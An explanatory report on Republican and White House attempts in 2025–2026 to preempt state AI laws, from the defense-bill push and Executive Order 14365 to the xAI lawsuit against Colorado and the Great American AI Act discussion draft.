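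On Wednesday, Quinlan wrote in StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, that Republicans were "again shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference told Quinlan that neither Senate Majority Leader Thune nor House Speaker Mike Johnson had done much yet to promote the language. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked the same day.

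By Thursday the White House seemed likely to delay that order, which increased the pressure on Congress. Two Republican aides told Axios that House leaders were pressing ahead, and Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* reported that several competing drafts were circulating. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was leading the effort with Scalise. Their main targets were new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

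By the end of the week, Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had publicly opposed adding the language. His committee was one of the two negotiating the final bill.

Reports from the time show that this attempt came in November 2025. Quinlan and Axios covered it in the week of November 17, as did Mitchell (2025) in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges*, written for a defense publication while the two chambers were in their final talks. A later trade-press account, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026), wrongly places the attempt in September 2025, perhaps confusing it with Cruz's framework, which came out that month. Quinlan's report wrongly names Cruz, rather than Tillis, as the only senator who voted to keep the summer ban, but its date is not in doubt. The language that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar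 negotiated in September 2026 is a different text, written ten months later.

### The texts that nobody published

Republican leaders never released any of the proposed language. Reporters gave four descriptions of it, and some of them may refer to the same text:

- On November 20, Axios' sources described language that mirrored California's major new AI law, presumably SB 53, which covers frontier developers.
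- The same sources described a "limited preemption model", but Axios did not report what the limits were. The authors might have covered fewer subjects, chosen a shorter period or exempted more state laws.
- In early December, Bloomberg reported that some proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Its article appears in Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).
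- After the attempt failed, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the proposal as overriding most state AI laws without adding any federal rules, which is close to what the House had passed in May.

For the largest developers, a federal version of SB 53 would have been a much smaller change than the summer ban, because they would have had roughly the same duties that California was about to impose. It would also have avoided most of the commandeering problem. But its effect on other state laws would have depended on the preemption clause. If the clause displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, Colorado could have kept its rules on automated decisions about jobs and loans. If it displaced all state AI laws, people turned down by hiring software would have lost their state protections, and the federal rules on catastrophic risk would not have replaced them.

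Nobody outside the talks could check which of these the drafters intended, or whether they had kept exceptions for criminal and child-safety laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported on December 4, after the attempt had ended, that it was still unclear what the text would have been.

The secrecy probably hurt the sponsors, because there were Democrats to bargain with. Moderate Democrats and members from California had told Punchbowl they were interested in a federal AI law that overrode state laws, but not in a blanket pause before a federal standard existed. Several conservative Republicans took the same view. Third Way, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, agreed with Trump that there should be one federal standard for AI development, but its technology director said in *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025) that the Republican proposals had "missed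 the mark". A published bill with real federal duties might have won some of these people over.

### Who objected, and why

Some Republicans objected mainly on principle. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, quoted Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia as saying, "Federalism must be preserved." She wanted states to keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else". In June, she had opposed the summer ban as a violation of states' rights.

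Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, gave more specific reasons for opposing the measure on the day Trump endorsed it. He called it "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would stop states from acting on censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, theft of intellectual property, and data centers' use of power and water. A state can regulate a data center's water supply without regulating AI. Because the measure had no text, neither DeSantis nor its sponsors could show whether the ban would cover such a law.

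Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders's position is less clear. In June she had led the letter from 17 Republican governors against the summer ban, which emphasized the protections states had already adopted against misuse of AI (Arkansas Governor's office, *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*). In November, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* (Justin) listed her among the critics, along with DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox. But when the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked about the revived ban, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not defend state laws. It said only that she looked forward to working with the administration to win the race against China and "also protect Americans" (Adams 2025, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, December 2). Trump's endorsement may have made it harder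 for a governor close to him to oppose the ban openly.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri called the measure "a terrible provision". But he told Fox News that he agreed Congress should create one national standard, and that it could start by banning chatbots for minors. Blackburn still wanted federal rules that would protect children and artists. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had helped to block the summer ban, opposed the measure because he doubted that Congress would get a law on AI right and distrusted the advice of experts with a financial interest in the result. A tougher federal standard might have satisfied Hawley and Blackburn, but probably not Johnson.

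A group of 280 state legislators published a letter on November 24 urging Congress to keep any such language out of the defense bill. The signers came from 43 states and included 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. They wrote that young people faced new risks online and that scammers were using AI against older people. They also argued, in a passage quoted by CIO Dive, that a blanket ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses" just as communities were looking for solutions. The association of state chief information officers, who run state governments' computer systems, sent its own letter.

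State attorneys general objected too. California's attorney general told congressional leaders that sensible regulation could coexist with growth, since the state was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies (California Attorney General's office, 2025). That figure is evidence against the claim that any state regulation drives companies away. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the newest laws, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect and most of these companies had grown without it.

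Civil rights and consumer groups had written to the leaders of Congress and of both Armed Services committees on November 19. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), cited the use of AI in hiring, housing, health care, policing and finance. Walter, whose organization represents civil rights groups, told Quinlan that the measure had nothing to do with defense and that technology companies were spending even more on lobbying than before. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

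### Why negotiators left it out

Rogers opposed the language on procedural grounds. By custom, he said, negotiators add an outside measure to the defense bill only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree. The four corners are the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* quotes him as saying they had not agreed in this case.

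The custom gave Democrats a say they had lacked under reconciliation. The relevant Senate committee was Commerce, so an objection from Cantwell, its senior Democrat, could have been enough to keep a new ban out. Republican leaders could have ignored the custom, which is not a binding rule, but they would have had to overrule Rogers, who needed votes from both parties for a bill directing nearly $1 trillion in military spending. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also opposed the language, which he saw as a giveaway to large technology companies at the states' expense.

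Supporters also needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and would have needed ten if Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson had voted no. On November 20, the Massachusetts Democrats Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked their colleagues to oppose any defense bill that included the ban, writing that "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law." The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which represents left-wing House Democrats, voted to oppose putting any such ban in the defense bill.

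Other Democrats objected to the method as much as to the ban. Representative Ted Lieu of California complained that the White House and some in the industry were talking only to Republican leaders instead of working with rank-and-file members of both parties. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona saw no connection between AI rules and the defense bill. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin said other bills were more suitable, but that supporters of the ban "always look to attach it to something that they know will pass". All three spoke to Jones for *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*.

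It is hard to know how many Democrats would have voted against the annual defense bill over state AI laws, and Republican leaders chose not to test this. Everett (2025) reported on December 1, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, that the two sides kept arguing during the Thanksgiving break, but that leaders would not let the dispute stop the defense bill from passing.

The attempt ended the next day. Thune said that the White House was still looking for language "that works but preserves states' rights", and that both sides were "kind of dug in". Cruz, who had led the summer effort, told Fox News that the White House was now driving the talks. Rogers said the idea had lost momentum and did not have enough support. Scalise then told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". PYMNTS quoted him as saying the measure needed "a separate coalition",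 and he said leaders were looking at other places for it.

Rogers had planned to release the negotiated bill on Thursday, December 4. Congressional leaders published it late on Sunday, December 7, without the AI language, according to a report in The Hill that Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Neither chamber had put the provision in the version it passed, so there was no vote to remove it and no record of how many members would have supported it, although Jones wrote that it had been "stripped" from the bill. On Monday morning, Trump announced that he would sign an executive order to limit state AI laws.

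## The executive order and the children's safety package, December 2025 to May 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he argued that fifty different state regimes make it harder for companies, particularly start-ups, to comply. He wanted Congress to help create a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until one existed, federal agencies would act against the state laws that the administration considered worst. Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

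The order gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
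- By the same date, the department had to declare states with listed laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from states that passed such laws and would not promise to stop enforcing them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when that law overrides state rules on AI outputs.
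- Once the list was out, the Federal Communications Commission had 90 days to start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two White House advisers, had to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

The recommendation could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Writing for LawAI, Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that these exceptions applied only to the recommendation. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one.

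### Why state laws stayed in force

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, not a statute, and the Supremacy Clause does not put a president's policy above state law. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only under powers Congress has given them. Bullock notes that Trump's order did not purport to preempt anything. Every state AI law remained as enforceable as it was before the signing, and a company that stopped complying because of the order would have been taking a serious risk.

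The task force could therefore win only by persuading a court that a state law violated the Constitution or existing federal law. One of the two arguments the order suggested was that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

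The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument in September 2025. Supporters of the argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cantaloupes grown in Arizona also had to be packed there. The Court said that a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court held that state laws are generally safe unless they deliberately favor the state's own businesses, and few people claim that the AI laws do. Even under the older test, a judge would have to decide that New York's legislature was wrong about the safety benefits of the RAISE Act. A law that imposed heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted the state's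 own would be much easier to challenge in court.

The second argument was that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. But there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock added that companies could have brought such cases themselves, but knew of none that had done so against the most prominent laws.

Bullock expected the funding threat to have more effect than the lawsuits, especially on small, rural conservative states. But the threat also had a legal problem, because Congress had created the broadband program and set its terms. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026) that the government has limited power to change grant conditions on its own.

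### A one-sentence memo to Utah

The administration had its clearest early success without using any of the order's legal tools. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, assess their models' risks and report certain safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers. A Utah House committee passed it in late January 2026.

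On February 12, the White House sent a memo about the bill to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long and calls the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The White House gave no legal argument and asked for no changes, so Fiefia had nothing to negotiate over.

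Days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle", or set aside, the bill, and it never received a final vote. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz understood the administration's concerns and said lawmakers would keep studying the subject. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". She was not neutral, but the timing and Schultz's response both support her account. Because there was no final vote, nobody can tell whether the bill would have passed without the memo.

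Fiefia had said in December that he supported a national framework, but that Congress should create it and states should be free to protect people in the meantime. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere to abandon such bills. The pressure continued, and in April Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also sought changes to bills from Republican lawmakers in other states, and that some of the people involved considered this improper.

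The Florida Senate passed an AI "Bill of Rights," supported by Governor Ron DeSantis, that would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. The Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to take it up because he agreed with the White House that AI was a federal matter. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting.

Other Republican-led states were less cautious. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed chatbot laws in 2026, and state legislators introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, a June Associated Press report carried in the Los Angeles Times. The White House seems to have had the most influence where a Republican leader could quietly keep a bill from a vote. It had little influence in Illinois, where the legislature passed its frontier AI bill almost unanimously.

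### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

In April, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described the administration's "first litigation move" against state regulation of AI, which court records confirm. The same Associated Press report, published later, still said the White House had given "no indication" that it had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money.

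Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It asked the federal court in Colorado to stop the state from enforcing the 2024 act against it. On April 24, the United States asked to join the case as a party. The judge agreed the same day, and the court entered the government's own complaint against Colorado. The Associated Press may have meant only that the administration had not started a lawsuit itself, but by June the administration had been a plaintiff against a state's AI law for more than a month.

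The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat people differently by race or sex. The act required companies to guard against unintended differences in how their systems affected protected groups, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. In the department's view, the state was therefore pushing companies to take race and sex into account. The department did not use either of the arguments suggested in the executive order.

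This argument also made it easier for the United States to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join an equal protection case as of right if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. But a win on this ground would help little against most of the other state laws in the dispute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, impose no comparable duty to prevent discrimination.

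The Attorney General had created the task force on January 9 and included the Justice Department's Civil Division in it (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The announcement about Colorado quoted the heads of the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division but did not mention the task force, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did.

All three parties then asked the court to pause the case because Colorado's legislature might replace the act before it took effect. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026) granted the request in a *Minute Order* of April 27. Under the order, Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily ban enforcement while the case continues. As worded, the order covers violations by any company, not only xAI.

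It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including the narrower act of May 2026. xAI does not have to ask for the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to carry out the law. The new act could therefore take effect as planned in January 2027 before the attorney general can enforce it.

This is the closest the administration has come to stopping enforcement of a state AI law, but Colorado agreed to the pause and no judge has found either version of the law unconstitutional. As of mid-November 2026, the only docket entry since April was the withdrawal of one lawyer. Legislators had begun trying to rewrite the act long before xAI sued, and Governor Jared Polis had wanted a weaker law, so the lawsuit doesn't explain why Colorado rewrote it.

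### Broadband money that nobody could spend

The agencies missed the order's March 11 deadlines. As of April 24, the Commerce Department had published neither its list of onerous laws nor the broadband notice, and the FTC's statement was also late, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Without the list, the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day period could not begin. Axios noted that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court.

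The broadband condition concerned money left over after states had planned their new networks. About $21 billion remained, roughly half of the program's budget, partly because the administration had cut construction costs. In June 2025, the administration had also withdrawn approval for spending the money on anything other than construction. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office said it needed more time to decide which other uses to permit and which states to exclude. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) reported that the office's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, expected the AI condition to affect "a handful of states". She said it was aimed at laws that directly affect AI development, rather than laws that touch on AI incidentally.

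House Democrats called any such exclusion "blatantly unlawful". They argued that it would be an impoundment, a refusal by the executive branch to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

By the end of September, the office had not issued the guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) described a letter from six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asking for its release. New Hampshire had received $18.6 million for construction and had nearly $200 million left for other uses, such as job training and connections for remote medical care. The Associated Press was therefore probably right that the administration had not withheld money from any state over its AI laws. But all the states were waiting, including those with no AI law that anyone in Washington objected to.

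### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late and only as a proposal. It is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning. Consumers generally expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that deliberately steers the answers away from what they expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

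The FTC then argued for conflict preemption, on the theory that a company cannot obey both a federal ban on distorting its system's answers and a state law that requires it to distort them. It said that a law like Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state had already replaced in May, was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Even under the commission's theory, companies can often avoid the conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) makes clear that the deception the commission describes comes from pursuing objectives the company has not disclosed. A lender that told applicants it adjusts its scoring system to comply with state discrimination law would have a good argument that it had followed that law without deceiving anyone. The theory also has little bearing on laws that require incident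 reports or published safety plans, since those laws do not tell companies to change what a model produces.

The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that a company does not deceive consumers by obeying a law meant to protect them, and that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the commission lacked this authority, because Congress had not displaced these laws. It also argued that the proposal violated the First Amendment by letting a federal agency decide which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF warned that the proposal was so vague that officials could use it to put informal pressure on AI companies.

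A final version of the statement would still be guidance rather than a binding rule. A court might consider the commission's reading of the FTC Act, but the statement alone could not stop Colorado from enforcing its law, so the administration needed Congress to act.

### The terms offered to Congress in March

The White House released its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and sets three limits on the states:

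- States could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security.
- They could not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.
- They could not penalize developers when someone else breaks the law using their models.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could still decide where data centers may be built and set rules for their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools.

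The ban on regulating development would mainly have affected the states' frontier laws. The limit on burdening AI use is harder to apply. An employer can usually reject a job applicant without explaining why. If a state requires an explanation only when software helped make the decision, the employer could say the state is burdening the use of AI for something otherwise lawful. Colorado would answer that the burden is not "undue". The framework does not define "undue", a word that had also caused trouble in the Cruz-Blackburn compromise of 2025.

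The March framework's exemption for state child safety laws was narrower than the one in Trump's December order, which covered laws on "child safety protections" in general. The framework refers to "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. A state could enforce such a ban against images made with AI, but it might be unable to enforce a law written to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, because that law would apply only to AI.

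### Preemption in exchange for child safety

House Republican leaders and the White House planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped would attract votes from both parties. PYMNTS, relaying a Washington Post newsletter, described this as a third try after preemption failed in the tax and defense bills. Unlike those two bills, the children's bills were obviously connected to online technology. They also addressed the concern about children that had helped end Blackburn's 2025 deal with Cruz.

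The bargain could have followed the White House framework. Parents would get more control over their children's accounts, and AI services that minors were likely to use would have to check ages and include features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI development and some of their power to regulate its use. A member of Congress who voted against preemption would also be voting against the protections for children.

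Republicans who favored child-safety laws had reasons to distrust this trade. The White House had just helped stop a Republican bill in Utah that would have required child-protection plans, and it had not said what was wrong with the bill. The 50 state lawmakers wrote their letter about the pressure on states, not the package in Congress, but they specifically mentioned efforts to protect young people from AI. They could reasonably ask whether a federal law written with the same White House would be as strong as the state laws it replaced. The framework also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its rules for children, but many supporters of such rules wanted families to be able to sue.

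Blackburn's own draft took the opposite approach to liability. She released it on the same Friday as the White House framework and presented it as a way to put Trump's order into law, with "one federal rulebook for AI". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it would give AI developers a duty of care, or a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and require safeguards for minors on chatbots and other platforms. The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue developers over defective designs or failures to warn. The draft would also phase out Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

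The two proposals also differed on copyright. Blackburn's draft would have declared that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The White House believed that such training was legal and wanted Congress to leave the question to the courts. AI companies would have had good reason to prefer differing state laws to Blackburn's draft, which offered them a single set of rules but would have exposed them to many more lawsuits.

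That Friday, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect the states' power to pass AI laws. Don Beyer of Virginia, one of its sponsors, said the White House wanted to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". A bill with enough liability to satisfy Blackburn might have won some of the Democratic votes that Republican leaders needed in the Senate, but it would have gone against the White House's recommendations and probably lost the industry's support.

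Axios reported in April that congressional Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that both parties could support. That week House Republicans released bills on data privacy instead and said they would turn to AI next. By June, the Associated Press described work on a national framework as stalled, and the plan to pair preemption with children's safety had not produced a law.

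## The House offer of federal rules in place of state ones, June to September 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose safety duties on the largest AI developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The 269-page proposal was a discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

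Obernolte had backed the ten-year ban of 2025 and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic had announced in April, moved her to support the bill. Unlike the Republican leaders who had tried to pass preemption through the defense bill, Obernolte and Trahan published their text, so both sides could argue about its wording.

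### What developers would have had to do

The draft's safety rules closely followed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as a comparison of the texts in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, a developer would have had to publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft puts the maximum fine at $1 million a day.

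The draft also required audits every six months to check whether a company complied with the rules and whether its safety plan was good enough to control the risks. Illinois requires yearly audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause the least trouble, because the companies they audit also pay them. Under the House draft, companies would still have hired their own auditors, but only ones licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The center could have revoked the license of an auditor that was not independent. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center, which had a budget of $15 million.

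In return, licensed auditors would have gained protection from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Plaintiffs could have sued them only over a death or serious injury caused by the auditors' willful misconduct, and would have had to prove that misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

States would have lost their own frontier laws but gained a role in enforcing the federal rules. A state attorney general could have asked for the audit reports and sued developers that broke the rules. But if the U.S. attorney general had already sued a developer over a violation, a state would have had to wait for that case to end before suing over the same violation.

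Bullock, who supports federal rules of this kind, found two gaps in the draft. It did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate and the company did nothing. It also protected whistleblowers only when they reported violations of federal law, though a company can create serious dangers without breaking any law. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both gaps.

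### Section 121, clause by clause

Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the limit on state laws. Subsection (a) contains a finding that the development of AI models requires "uniform Federal oversight", and gives the section's purpose as preempting state rules "specifically targeting" that development. Judges may use a finding to interpret an unclear clause, though the finding itself creates no duties.

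Under subsection (b), no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, and models of every size, although the draft's safety duties applied only to frontier developers. For those developers, Section 121 worked as ceiling preemption, replacing state rules with federal ones. For smaller companies, it was closer to the 2025 moratorium, because states could not regulate how these companies trained their models and the draft set no federal safety rules for them.

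Subsection (c) contains the savings clauses:

- States would keep their generally applicable laws. The section also would not change any remedy under common law, so a family could still sue a chatbot company over a defective product.
- States could regulate anything that happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including how companies distribute, sell or use AI products.
- States would keep the powers that the draft itself gave them, such as an attorney general's power to sue under the audit rules.

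Under subsection (d), the ban would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The section on audits had the same expiry date, so if Congress did nothing, the public would lose the protection of audits when companies lost their protection from state laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the expiry date as a way to force Congress to stay engaged.

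Subsection (e) defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing what to train the model for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further for a particular purpose, counts as the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to summarize patient records would therefore be a developer until it put the model to use.

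Most of the legal uncertainty comes from the words "specifically regulating". According to Bullock, no existing federal preemption clause uses them, so there is no firm precedent. They are narrower than "relating to", the airline law's phrase, which would cover any state law connected to AI development. But they are broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal commercial email law, which applies only to state laws that name the forbidden subject.

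Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law makes companies do, regardless of its wording. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on the *sale* of certain meat as regulation of slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling chatbots that encourage self-harm could count as regulating development if companies had to retrain their models to comply. Bullock is therefore unsure whether chatbot laws like Idaho's would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty, though it thinks a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to defend.

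Bullock also predicts that the clause would "almost certainly" preempt the Texas law and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. This is plausible for Texas, since part of its law forbids developing certain systems. The prediction seems too strong for Colorado, because most of what its law requires, such as telling people about a decision and letting them appeal to a human, happens after deployment.

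Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark images, audio and video made with AI. Section 121 would block all five in the same way, but the two groups differ in what would replace them. The draft contained close federal counterparts to the first three laws. It had no replacement for AB 2013's training-data summaries for smaller developers, and it would have replaced the watermarking requirement with a voluntary standard.

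### The objections and the sponsors' answers

House Democrats' AI commission, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its members wrote in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They had consulted unions, companies, civil society groups and academics, and reported that many of these organizations also thought the draft could not serve as a basis for talks. They did not name the organizations or say which provisions they wanted to change. Bullock, who considers the draft the best federal proposal for frontier AI so far, asked which bill would meet the moment if this one did not.

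The draft included a provision for workers that would have required employers who must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff to estimate how much of it was due to AI. But unions also have an interest in state rules on how companies design hiring and management software, and Section 121 could have blocked some of those rules.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the preemption clause. State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill had failed after the White House opposed it, also signed. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the lawmakers predicted that the technology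 industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws that the sponsors had never meant to block.

That prediction is plausible, because companies would have had a new, untested phrase to argue about and a Supreme Court precedent that helped them. Even a weak case could have delayed a state law for much of the three years.

The state lawmakers were only partly right when they wrote that the draft would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place. The draft contained duties similar to those in the three frontier laws, and it required stricter audits. Their criticism was fair for other laws they mentioned, such as rules to keep companies from developing AI in ways that discriminate against workers or home buyers.

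Civil rights groups made a related objection. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said, "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Trahan's office answered that the draft preserved generally applicable laws, including those on civil rights. A state could still have used its ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose software rejected older applicants. But it probably could not have required the developer to test for that bias before release, when it would be easiest to fix.

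Some opponents rejected the trade entirely. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition of organizations told congressional leaders that the ban on state regulation was "the heart of this proposal" and "the rest is wrapping". The coalition saw some value in the draft's transparency rules and training programs but argued that Congress could pass them separately. Congress could do so, but Obernolte had been seeking preemption for months, and he and other Republicans would probably have had less reason to vote for audits without it.

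Bullock took a middle position. He thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more capable, states may want rules that no legislature would have accepted in 2026, and Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws. Bullock suggested a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress would override state laws on catastrophic risk only where it set equivalent federal ones. He believed most people in AI safety would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

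But Bullock also warned against doing nothing. On June 12, the Trump administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock argued that without a law, officials would keep improvising like this, with doubtful legal authority and no fair process for the company.

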